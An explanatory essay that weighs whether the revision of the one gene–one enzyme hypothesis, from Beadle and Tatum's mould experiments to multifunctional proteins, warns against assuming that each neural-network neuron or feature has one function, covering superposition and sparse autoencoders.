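# Does the history of "one gene, one enzyme" warn against assuming that one neuron or feature has one function?

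## The two assumptions, and the terms needed to compare them

According to the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis, each gene determines the specificity of one enzyme and so controls one chemical step in a living cell. George Beadle and Edward Tatum based their bread mould experiments on this idea in the early 1940s, and biologists later revised it. Many interpretability researchers, who try to work out how artificial neural networks compute, started from a similar idea. They assumed that each neuron in a network stands for one concept or, where that fails, that each "feature" they can extract from many neurons does. Whether the history of the genetic hypothesis is a reason to doubt the newer assumption depends on exactly what the two have in common, and the vocabulary of both fields makes that hard to see.

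Both assumptions are one-to-one, meaning that each unit has only one function and each function has only one unit. Either claim can fail without the other. For example, every clerk in a shop may have only one job, even though three of them work on the tills.

| | Genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A unit has only one function | Each gene determines one enzyme | Each neuron (or feature) stands for one concept |
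| A function has only one unit | Each enzyme owes its specificity to one gene | Each concept has one neuron (or feature) |

Beadle stated the hypothesis in two forms that correspond roughly to the two sides of this distinction. In his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (Beadle, 1958), the general form is that "genes in general have single primary functions", which in many cases means directing the specificity of an enzyme. The narrower form is that everything specific about a given enzyme comes from a single gene. A gene with two jobs would count against the general form, whereas an enzyme that needs two genes would count only against the narrower one.

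In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write that if neurons and features matched one-to-one, a researcher could understand a neural network completely by describing every neuron and its connections. But they note that real neurons often don't match single features, especially in language models.

Both one-to-one rules began more as defaults than as laws without exceptions. In *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle and Tatum (1941) already expected genes' control of reactions to range from simple one-to-one relations to "relations of great complexity". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying networks neuron by neuron, but called their claims speculative. They reported that thousands of hours of looking had persuaded them that the typical neuron (or some other combination of neurons) is understandable,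 and then described neurons that break the pattern.

### Genes, enzymes and traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as the pattern for a product, usually a protein. A polypeptide is a single chain of amino acids, the raw form of a protein. A working protein consists of one or more of these chains, which may come from different genes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and its specificity is which substance it acts on and what it does to that substance.

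A multi-subunit enzyme is one enzyme built from several polypeptides. If those polypeptides come from different genes, one function needs more than one unit, and the narrower form of Beadle's hypothesis is false for that enzyme. A multienzyme complex, by contrast, is a group of physically joined enzymes that carry out successive reactions. Each enzyme can still have its own gene, so such complexes do not by themselves contradict anything Beadle proposed.

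Pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (2024) gives the classic example, phenylketonuria. People with this disease have a defect in the single gene for an enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. The results include intellectual disability, eczema and unusual pigmentation. The gene therefore affects at least three traits, but all of these effects follow from the one thing it does directly, which is to specify an enzyme for one reaction. What a gene does directly is its primary function, and this is what Beadle meant by "single primary functions". The gene behind phenylketonuria is therefore pleiotropic and also fits the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis.

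Other cases look less like one cause with many consequences. *Beyond Mendel* (2026) cites the HOX genes of the fruit fly, which it says set up the axis from head to tail in the embryo and later regulate how motor neurons develop. It also calls it the exception for one gene to govern a trait, or for a gene's main function to concern just one trait, and so rejects both halves of the one-to-one assumption at the level of traits. Biologists have argued for a century about how common pleiotropy is, according to *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025). The question remains open, partly because biologists define pleiotropy differently. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues count any multiple effects of the same genetic alteration, while some biologists require the affected traits to be unrelated,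 a judgement that changes as people learn more about the chemistry.

The old rule has held up better at the level of proteins. LibreTexts' *The Function of Genes*, a textbook chapter, acknowledges many exceptions but still teaches that each gene generally yields a protein with a distinct function. So whether a gene does one thing depends heavily on whether the question is about the molecule or the organism.

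### Neurons, activations and features

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic procedure arranged in layers. A neuron here is one computing unit in the network, not a brain cell. It takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (a number set for that connection during training), adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers can ablate it (switch it off) and see what changes, much as a geneticist knocks out a gene.

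A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input. These activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 7 to one part of neuron 30. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along its own axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or the use of French in a text. Most researchers identify a feature with a direction, but they disagree about the rest of the definition, which affects whether the one-to-one assumption can be wrong at all. Olah and colleagues define a feature loosely, as a number computed from the input, and their glossary has an entry for features with several unrelated meanings. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that can't be broken down into simpler independent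 factors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a working definition of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron, and warned against settling on any definition too early.

An experiment could refute the claim that each feature stands for one concept if any direction can be a feature. But if a feature is by definition something without separable parts, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because a researcher who finds that a supposed feature has two meanings can conclude that it was never a feature.

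A neuron or feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that appear unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is the one Olah and colleagues label 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes how to test whether the neuron detects a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If it detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, and images generated to activate it as strongly as possible should contain other sleek things. Those images instead contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

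Language models also have such neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have no obvious concept in common.

Neurons with several meanings make it hard to read a network as a wiring diagram. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between concepts, which can't be considered separately.

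### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

Take three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and only two dimensions to store them in. With three axes, each feature could have its own. With two, a cautious designer would store two features and drop the third. Superposition keeps all three by assigning them unit vectors (arrows of length one) in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

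- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

These arrows are the columns of a matrix W. The product Wx stores an input x by adding up the arrows of the features that are present. Reading the features back means measuring how far the stored point lies along each of the three arrows, then applying ReLU, which gives ReLU(WᵀWx) for the whole procedure. The overlap between two arrows is their dot product, the sum of the products of their coordinates, and here it is −1/2 for every pair. Before ReLU, each feature therefore reads as 1 on its own arrow and as −1/2 on each of the others.

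| Features present | Stored point | Reading before ReLU | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−1/2, √3/2) | (−1/2, 1, −1/2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, the network recovers each at only half its correct strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as when none are active.

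The axes represent neurons in this example. The first axis has a value of 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. It is polysemantic, even though the three features are unrelated. A researcher who looked only at positive values would mistake it for a detector of feature 1 alone. One half of the one-to-one assumption can also hold while the other fails. Feature 1 needs only the first axis, but the other two features use that axis too. Features 2 and 3 each need both axes.

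The scheme is worthwhile only if the features are rarely present together. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. If p is one half, 57 per cent of inputs with at least one feature present contain two or more and are recovered incorrectly. If p is one in a hundred, about 1 per cent are. The triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features an axis each and always guessing the average value for the third produces an error of p − p², which is larger whenever p is below one third. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are mostly absent, or "sparse", as researchers call them.

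Networks can learn the triangle through training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form, with an adjustable constant b added before the ReLU, on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. A network never stored more features than it had dimensions if it lacked the ReLU or if the features were almost always present. As the features became sparser, networks with the ReLU stored extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues defined each feature's share of a dimension as its squared length divided by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with its direction. For the triangle this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds, so the three features together fill the two dimensions exactly.

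Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a related model and found that the best solution tends to give each of the most important features its own dimension, have moderately important features share dimensions, and ignore the rest. On that account, a network should contain both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several.

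In large spaces the gain is far greater than three for two. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Real networks may not make full use of this, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over. Their toy model shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how much of it a given language model contains.

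A real network, InceptionV1, provides suggestive evidence. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars and apparently nothing else. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is a distributed representation, in which many neurons jointly carry a concept. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, it probably didn't mix them in the next layer because it couldn't tell them apart. Mixing them makes sense as a way to use fewer neurons, provided that cars and dogs seldom need to be detected in the same place.

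### Other ways for a neuron to have several meanings

Polysemanticity is an observation about what activates a neuron. Superposition is one explanation of it, though people in the field often use the two words interchangeably. Several other mechanisms would produce the same observation.

The simplest reason a neuron might respond to several features is that the features do not line up with the neurons. For example, in a network with two features and two neurons, one feature might raise both activations while the other raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each feature lies along its own axis. Scherlis and colleagues mention this case but set it aside to study superposition.

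Sometimes such mixtures are part of the calculation itself. A network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and its neurons will then respond to the sum and the difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will report that every neuron has two meanings. One could equally say that each neuron has one meaning, either the sum or the difference, and that the researcher was looking for the wrong concepts.

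A network might also use a non-linear code, in which meaning depends on more than direction. For example, a moderate activation of a neuron could mean one thing and a very strong activation another. Or the code could be compositional. Three neurons that are each on or off can represent eight concepts in binary. Each neuron is then on for four concepts, which may be unrelated, and only the pattern across all three neurons identifies a concept.

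Training can favour a neuron with two meanings even where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, but the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues use this example to explain why they did not get neurons with single meanings when they tried to build language models without superposition. Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another possible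 cause of neurons with several meanings, because it can lead a network to store the same feature across several neurons.

Finally, a unit may seem to have several meanings only because the observer lacks the concept that unites them. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see a unit that tracks entropy respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and label it polysemantic. The sleekness test is good at ruling out shared properties that people can think of, but much less good at ruling out those they have no word for.

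These explanations call for different remedies. If the features are only misaligned with the neurons, a rotation will recover them, and there will be no more features than neurons. If they are in superposition, no rotation can separate them all, and the list of units has to be longer than the list of neurons. If the code is non-linear or compositional, a list of directions may be the wrong thing to look for.

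### Sparse autoencoders

One response to a polysemantic neuron is to keep it as the unit of analysis and describe all its meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with cooperating AI agents that break a neuron's activations into small components of meaning, cluster them and refine an explanation for each cluster. A more radical response is to change the unit, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

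An SAE is a second network, trained to approximate the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent matches one feature. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder takes the list of activations x and computes a strength fᵢ for every latent i, using a weighted sum followed by ReLU. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction for latent i and b is a constant. Training reduces both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations and the sum of the strengths. The penalty on strengths drives most of them to zero, so only a few latents are active for each input. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion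 samples of its activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. They took no position on whether a network is made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

An SAE is trained to find sparsely active directions, which the superposition hypothesis predicts. Using an SAE moves the one-to-one assumption from neurons to latents, where it has to be tested again.

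### Existing comparisons between genes and networks

Few people have compared genes with the parts of a neural network, and mostly they have done so in passing. The most direct comparison is a short blog post by the writer Robin Sloan, *How the universe stores information* (2025). Sloan observes that the whole human genome explained less about people than many had hoped, and that having every number inside an AI model does not make the model readable. He attributes both disappointments to each symbol having several meanings, so that one gene or one weight can do many things in many contexts. He identifies this with superposition and wonders whether it is simply how the universe tends to store information.

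Sloan writes about weights, the strengths of connections, whereas most of the interpretability debate is about neurons and features. His choice is defensible, because 25 connections share one weight in the example from Olah and colleagues, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a note on "weight superposition", appeared six days after his post. But a post of a few paragraphs cannot establish that genes and weights have several roles for the same reason. Superposition is a claim about having more features than dimensions. The gene behind phenylketonuria affects both skin and brain because one missing reaction has consequences in both, not because there are too few genes.

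Kwon, Pan and colleagues (2024) make a longer comparison in the opposite direction, from language to biology, in *On knowing a gene*. They propose that a gene's function depends on the state of the cell, just as a word's meaning depends on its sentence ("apple" the fruit, "apple" the computer). They argue that databases of gene function resemble the dictionaries of the 1990s, which could list a word's senses but not identify which one applied in a given sentence. They would replace the list with a vector learned from experiments that disable genes in many kinds of cell. Sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, can then model a pleiotropic gene as a mixture of a few underlying functions.

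In their scheme, a gene corresponds to a word, and disabling a gene corresponds to blanking out a word in a reading test. The scheme does not involve neurons. They also advise caution about the analogy, because genes do not come in a fixed order as words do, and parts of the genome such as promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts) have no counterpart in the model of language that they borrow. Interpretability researchers might look to genetics for a warning about units with several functions, but these geneticists are looking to language models for a way to deal with genes that have several functions.

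## How the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis was proposed and revised

The idea that genes work through enzymes is decades older than Beadle and Tatum's experiments. Early in the twentieth century, the physician Archibald Garrod studied alcaptonuria, an inherited condition in which urine turns black when exposed to air. People with the condition excrete homogentisic acid, which other people break down. Garrod concluded that they lack the enzyme for this step because they do not have the normal form of one gene.

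Geneticists took little notice of Garrod's work. In his Nobel lecture, Beadle said that apart from a few early books, he could find no widely used genetics textbook from before the 1940s that mentioned alcaptonuria, and that he and Tatum had only rediscovered what Garrod already knew. Norman Horowitz, who joined their laboratory in 1942, thought this gave Garrod too much credit. In *Fifty Years Ago* (1991), Horowitz points out that in 1914 the one thing that seemed clear about enzymes was that they were not proteins, and he doubts that Garrod could have had the one gene–one enzyme idea in mind. Garrod also had only a handful of human diseases to work with, while Beadle and Tatum found a way to produce such defects almost at will.

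### Two eye colours in the fruit fly

Beadle first came to the problem through fruit flies. In 1935 he went to Paris to work with Boris Ephrussi, who wanted to know how genes act during development. After failing to grow fly tissue in culture, they turned to transplants. A fly larva contains small buds of tissue that later become the adult's organs. They learned to move an eye bud from one larva into the body of another, which then developed into a fly with three eyes.

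A transplanted fly eye usually keeps the colour its own genes would give it, whatever the host. But Alfred Sturtevant had noticed an exception in a mutant called vermilion, whose eyes have the bright red pigment of a normal fly but lack the brown one. In flies whose bodies were a patchwork of vermilion and normal tissue, the vermilion eye tissue often came out the normal colour, as if some substance had reached it from the normal tissue. Beadle and Ephrussi confirmed this by putting vermilion eyes into normal larvae, where the eyes developed normal colour. They then tested all of the roughly 26 eye-colour mutants known at the time, and only one other, cinnabar, clearly behaved the same way.

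Cinnabar eyes also lack the brown pigment and look just like vermilion ones. Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted eyes from each mutant into the other to find out whether both were missing the same substance.

| Transplant | Expected if both lack the same substance | Expected if they lack two independent substances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermilion eye in cinnabar host | Stays mutant | Becomes normal | Became normal |
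| Cinnabar eye in vermilion host | Stays mutant | Becomes normal | Stayed mutant |

Neither expectation fits both results. Beadle and Ephrussi explained them by supposing that there are two substances and that the fly makes one from the other:

precursor → v⁺ substance → cn⁺ substance → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the first arrow and the cinnabar mutation blocks the second. A cinnabar host can therefore make the v⁺ substance but can't convert it to cn⁺. Some of the v⁺ reaches the transplanted vermilion eye, which can't make v⁺ but can carry out every later step, so the eye turns brown. A vermilion host makes neither substance, so a cinnabar eye placed in it doesn't get the cn⁺ it needs.

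Chemists later identified the two substances as kynurenine and 3-hydroxykynurenine, both derived from the amino acid tryptophan. Tatum, a biochemist Beadle had hired, spent years trying to isolate the v⁺ substance and had crystals of it by 1940. Adolf Butenandt's group in Germany identified it first by testing chemicals already known to be related to tryptophan.

The scheme assigned one gene to each reaction, and since most reactions in cells need an enzyme, this led easily to the idea of one gene for each enzyme. Beadle recalled that he and Ephrussi already had the concept clearly in mind, though not the name. He also traced the narrower form of the hypothesis, that an enzyme gets its whole specificity from one gene, to these flies. Of the 26 mutants, only one blocked the first reaction and only one blocked the second. If the enzyme for either reaction had needed two genes, a second mutant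 might have turned up with the same block. This inference is reasonable but weak, because it rests on only two reactions and on whichever mutants geneticists had happened to find.

### The bread mould method

The chemistry was the slow part of the fly work. A geneticist would start from a visible mutant and then spend years finding out which reaction had gone wrong. During one of Tatum's lectures on comparative biochemistry, Beadle realised that he could instead start from reactions that chemists already understood, such as those that make vitamins and amino acids, and look for mutants that had lost them.

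A second advantage was that experimenters could study a mutant that would normally die because it can't make an essential vitamin, by supplying the vitamin. Beadle and Tatum complained in 1941 that geneticists were largely restricted to traits an organism can survive without, which had encouraged a belief that genes control only superficial characters.

They chose the red bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. It needs only sugar, salts and one vitamin, biotin, and so must make all its other vitamins and amino acids itself. It also carries a single set of chromosomes for most of its life, so there is no second, working copy of a gene to mask a mutation. The procedure had five steps:

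1. Irradiate asexual spores with X-rays, then cross them with a strain of the opposite mating type.
2. Pick out the resulting sexual spores one at a time and grow each on "complete" medium, a rich mixture containing yeast extract and as many nutrients as a mutant might need.
3. Move a little of each culture to "minimal" medium, which contains only sugar, salts and biotin. A culture that grew on the rich mixture but fails here has probably lost the ability to make something.
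4. Add single vitamins or amino acids to the minimal medium, one after another, until the culture grows. This identifies the missing nutrient.
5. Cross the mutant with a normal strain. The mould packs its sexual spores in sacs of eight. If the defect lies in one gene, four of the eight spores will need the nutrient and four will not.

Beadle and Tatum did not know how rare such mutants would be. Horowitz (1990) reports in *George Wells Beadle*, a memoir of his former colleague, that they agreed to test 5,000 spores before giving up, and that they stored more than a thousand before testing any so that they would not lose heart early. The culture from spore 299 needed vitamin B6, and the one from spore 1,085 needed vitamin B1. A third mutant needed p-aminobenzoic acid. In the 1941 paper they described all three mutants but reported the genetics of only number 299. They soon had dozens more.

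None of these steps measures an enzyme. The cross in step 5 shows that a single gene is at fault, and the rescue in step 4 shows that a single compound is enough to repair the damage. The claim that the gene acted through one enzyme was an interpretation, and Beadle and Tatum had held it before they irradiated any spores. In his Nobel lecture, Beadle said that the hypothesis had led to the mould experiments, not the other way round, as some people thought. He said they were so sure of it that they never doubted the mutants existed and worried only about their frequency.

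### Seven genes for arginine

A stricter test was whether different genes controlled different steps in the same pathway. By 1945 the laboratory had enough mutants to check. In *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora*, Tatum and Beadle reasoned that if each gene affects only one enzyme, two different genes in the same pathway should block different reactions. A compound before the block should not help the mutant grow, whereas one after it should work about as well as the end product. The compound just before the block might pile up, because the mutant keeps making it but can't use it.

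Their best example was arginine, an amino acid that the mould makes through two simpler compounds, ornithine and citrulline. Adrian Srb and Horowitz had found at least seven genes involved in making arginine and sorted them by which of the three compounds each mutant could grow on.

| Where the block lies | Genes known | Grows on ornithine? | Grows on citrulline? | Grows on arginine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
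| Before ornithine | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Between ornithine and citrulline | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Between citrulline and arginine | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The pattern in the table is what a chain of separately controlled steps would produce, but it doesn't show that each step has only one gene. Four genes acted before ornithine, in reactions that nobody had identified. Two genes acted between ornithine and citrulline, and Tatum and Beadle matched them to two steps that the biochemist Hans Krebs had suggested. In both places, they were more confident in the number of genes than in the number of reactions. If a third gene had appeared between ornithine and citrulline, they could have proposed a third reaction.

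The evidence that mutants accumulate the compound before a blocked step was mixed. One mutant could make tryptophan from indole but not from anthranilic acid, the compound just before indole in the pathway, and anthranilic acid accumulated in its cultures. But Tatum and Beadle admitted that such cases were the exception. They suggested that many of the missing intermediates were unstable and that the mould converted them into other compounds as fast as it made them.

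Beadle published the general statement in a review the same year. As Horowitz quotes it, an enzyme will "usually have its final specificity set by one and only one gene". Beadle extended the claim to other distinctive proteins, such as antigens. Popular versions tend to drop "usually". Horowitz named the idea the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis in 1948.

### Pleiotropy was the first objection

Biologists knew long before 1945 that single genes can affect many traits (pleiotropy), and this was one of their main reasons for not believing Beadle. A common short version of the history is therefore wrong to say that pleiotropy was discovered later and brought the hypothesis down. Beadle's *Recollections* (1974) repeats an explanation Sturtevant gave Horowitz, that geneticists resisted the simple link between gene and enzyme because they widely believed that genes have many effects. Horowitz's own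 account adds the influence of E. B. Wilson, one of the most prominent American biologists of the period. Wilson held in 1925 that all of the hereditary material is involved, directly or indirectly, in producing every character, a view that makes it hardly sensible to ask what one gene does.

Tatum and Beadle answered the objection in 1945. They granted that the pleiotropic genes of other organisms seem at first glance hard to reconcile with a one-to-one relation, but suggested that a gene might have one primary product that the organism uses in several ways, or one primary defect that has several further effects.

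The mould provided a good example of a knock-on effect. One mutant can't make the amino acid lysine, and it also stops growing when arginine is added to its food. A simple list of the mutation's effects would include both, but August Doermann, a student in the laboratory, had worked out that the second follows from the first. Added arginine interferes with the mould's use of lysine from outside, but not with its use of lysine it makes itself. Normal mould makes its own lysine, so it grows despite the arginine. The mutant depends on lysine from outside, so it starves. The lost reaction therefore explains the sensitivity to arginine without a second function for the gene.

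This was a reasonable reply, and phenylketonuria works in the same way. But it partly depended on analysis that had not yet been done. Tatum and Beadle predicted that every apparent case of multiple effects in the mould would, "when completely analyzed", turn out to come from a shared primary reaction or from secondary interactions. Someone who relies on this prediction can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the analysis is not yet complete.

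Tatum and Beadle did report the awkward cases, which were mutants that needed two nutrients instead of one. A single mutation left one strain unable to make either isoleucine or valine. These amino acids are chemically similar, so Tatum and Beadle guessed that the mould makes both from a common precursor or with a common enzyme. The mutation does affect one enzyme that works in both pathways, according to *Beadle's progeny* (Davis, 2007), a memoir by a biologist who joined the group at Caltech in 1958.

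Two other strains, 17084 and 1090, were harder to explain. In each, a single-gene mutation seemed to block production of both halves of vitamin B1, thiazole and pyrimidine, which have no obvious chemical connection. Tatum and Beadle suggested that perhaps the mutation blocked production of only one half, and that an unfinished intermediate then reacted with the other half and used it up. But they wrote that further study of the two strains would be of the utmost importance for deciding whether the one-to-one relation held in general.

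Other researchers seem to have been less scrupulous. Davis writes that by 1951 a great many problematic mutants had accumulated, and that people ignored them in favour of the easy ones. Max Delbrück raised a deeper worry that the method could never have recovered certain kinds of exception, and Horowitz and Urs Leupold tried to address it with an experiment in 1951.

### From one enzyme to one polypeptide

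The hypothesis had to be reworded because some proteins contain polypeptide chains that come from different genes. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has two α chains and two β chains. In 1957 Vernon Ingram compared normal haemoglobin with haemoglobin from people with sickle-cell disease and traced the difference to a single amino acid. The change is in the β chain, while the α chain, which comes from another gene, is the same in both. Each gene determines one kind of chain, so haemoglobin needs two genes.

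Beadle had written in 1945 that his rule also held for other proteins, so haemoglobin was a fair counterexample even though it isn't an enzyme. Davis writes that the motto from then on was "one gene, one polypeptide".

Some enzymes were also found to be built from unlike chains. Charles Yanofsky worked at Yale with David Bonner, another veteran of the Stanford group. In his third year there, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Yanofsky changed projects so that he could choose an enzyme to test the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis. According to the encyclopedia entry *Charles Yanofsky*, his later work made tryptophan synthase, which completes the production of tryptophan, the first enzyme shown to contain two dissimilar subunits. In the bacterium *E. coli*, each subunit comes from its own gene.

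The same enzyme also supplied some of the best evidence for the principle behind the rule. In *The complete amino acid sequence of the tryptophan synthetase A protein*, Yanofsky, Drapeau and colleagues (1967) worked out the order of all the amino acids in one of the enzyme's two subunits and compared it with a map of mutations in the gene. Mutations further along the gene changed amino acids further along the chain. The mistake in the old wording was to assume that an enzyme is always a single chain.

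In Beadle and Tatum's own main example, too, two genes turned out to specify one enzyme. The two genes between ornithine and citrulline are called *arg-2* and *arg-3*. The mould makes citrulline in two steps, as Tatum and Beadle had supposed: it makes a small molecule called carbamyl phosphate, then joins it to ornithine. Davis found plenty of the joining enzyme in both mutants, and he and his colleagues eventually showed that *arg-2* and *arg-3* each specify one part of the enzyme that makes carbamyl phosphate, rather than controlling one step each, as would have been natural to assume. The *arg-2* part is a small chain that takes nitrogen from the amino acid glutamine, and the larger *arg-3* part does the rest. A third gene, *arg-12*, specifies the joining enzyme. The prediction that different genes in a pathway must control different reactions had therefore failed in the pathway that was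 supposed to confirm it, though nobody could have known this in 1945.

### Why enzyme complexes are a different matter

Short accounts often include "enzyme complexes" among the findings that overthrew the hypothesis. The phrase covers both multi-subunit enzymes, such as the one that *arg-2* and *arg-3* specify, and multienzyme complexes. Only the multi-subunit enzymes contradict the narrower form of Beadle's rule.

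Pyruvate dehydrogenase in *E. coli*, which prepares the products of sugar breakdown for use as fuel, is a complex of many copies of three different enzymes. Each enzyme catalyzes its own reaction and is encoded by its own gene, as Beadle would have expected.

The hypothesis concerned single chemical steps, so it makes no difference whether the enzymes for successive steps float separately in the cell or stick together in a complex. The complex can be seen as doing one job, turning pyruvate into the next compound, with three genes. The whole arginine pathway can also be seen as doing one job, and it needs at least seven genes, but nobody thought that this counted against the hypothesis.

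Tryptophan synthase can be counted as one enzyme or two. It carries out the last two reactions in the pathway, and each of its two kinds of subunit can still perform one of them when separated, though far more slowly than when they are joined. The original rule holds if the subunits are two enzymes that speed each other up, but not if they are parts of a single enzyme. Biochemists settled on the singular name, though the chemistry doesn't require it. Part of the disagreement about how many exceptions there are to the rule comes from choices like this about what to count as one enzyme.

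### One chain with several jobs

Haemoglobin and tryptophan synthase each perform one function but need two genes. The opposite exception, a gene with more than one function of its own, was harder to establish. A geneticist had to rule out the 1945 explanation of pleiotropy, that a mutation's several effects all follow from the loss of one reaction.

Davis came across such a gene almost by accident. When he arrived at Caltech, Herschel Mitchell handed him a small set of mutants that needed pyrimidines, which cells use to build DNA and RNA, and remarked that one of them, *pyr-3*, was "funny". The oddity lay in an enzyme called aspartate transcarbamylase, which joins carbamyl phosphate to another molecule at the start of the pyrimidine pathway. One *pyr-3* mutant had none of this enzyme at all. Other mutants of the same gene had as much as normal mould or more, and still couldn't make pyrimidines.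 When nuclei of both kinds shared the same cells, the mould grew, so each kind evidently supplied something that the other lacked. (Seymour Benzer's functional definition of a gene, which rests on this sort of test, would make *pyr-3* look like two genes.)

Davis had to find the missing second function. The most likely candidate was making carbamyl phosphate. The mould needs carbamyl phosphate to make both pyrimidines and arginine, so a mutant that couldn't make it should need to be supplied with both, as bacterial mutants of this kind do. But the *pyr-3* mutants did not need arginine.

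A clue came from a strain that Mary Mitchell had found in 1948. It carried one of the puzzling *pyr-3* mutations, but a mutation in another gene had restored its ability to live without added pyrimidines. Davis discovered that this second mutation damaged the arginine pathway, removing about 97 per cent of the enzyme that joins carbamyl phosphate to ornithine.

In 1961 Davis proposed that the mould has two separate enzymes for making carbamyl phosphate, one for arginine and one for pyrimidines, and that each supply normally stays in its own pathway. In his model, the puzzling *pyr-3* mutants lack the supply meant for pyrimidines. If the arginine pathway can't use up its own supply, the surplus enters the pyrimidine pathway and makes up for the loss. Davis describes the model as a "towering work of imagination", since he had no biochemical evidence that the second enzyme existed.

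The laboratories of Davis and José Reissig detected the second enzyme in 1967, and in 1970 Davis and Larry Williams showed that the puzzling mutants lacked it. Williams and colleagues also found that this enzyme and aspartate transcarbamylase stayed together during purification, as two activities of one protein would. Some mutants lacked one activity, some the other, and some both. The gene specified a single polypeptide containing two different enzymes.

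The product of the *his-3* gene in the same mould carries out three separate reactions in the synthesis of the amino acid histidine. By 1968 genetic mapping had shown that mutations that abolish only one of the three activities fall in distinct regions of the gene, while some other mutations abolish all three. Biologists have sometimes called the *his-3* protein a multienzyme complex, which may be one source of the idea that complexes refuted Beadle. But this case counts against him because all three activities come from one gene.

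One reason biochemists missed such proteins is that when they broke cells open to extract the contents, the cell's own protein-cutting enzymes tended to chop them into pieces that still worked separately. A single protein with two activities then looked like two ordinary enzymes. Davis says researchers fully appreciated the problem only in the 1970s.

Genes such as *pyr-3* and *his-3* violate the general form of the hypothesis, that each gene has a single primary function. They are consistent with "one gene–one polypeptide", a weaker claim about what a gene makes that leaves open how many functions the product can have. Biologists had kept a one-to-one relation, but it now linked genes to their products instead of their functions.

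### RNA genes and splicing

Even as a rule about products, one gene–one polypeptide had exceptions. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA and then uses the RNA as instructions for assembling a chain of amino acids. For some genes, the RNA is itself the working product, and the cell makes no protein from it. Ribosomal RNA forms much of the machinery that assembles proteins, transfer RNA brings amino acids to that machinery, and other RNAs help regulate genes. These exceptions are a problem for the word "polypeptide" more than for the one-to-one idea, since such a gene can still have one product with one job.

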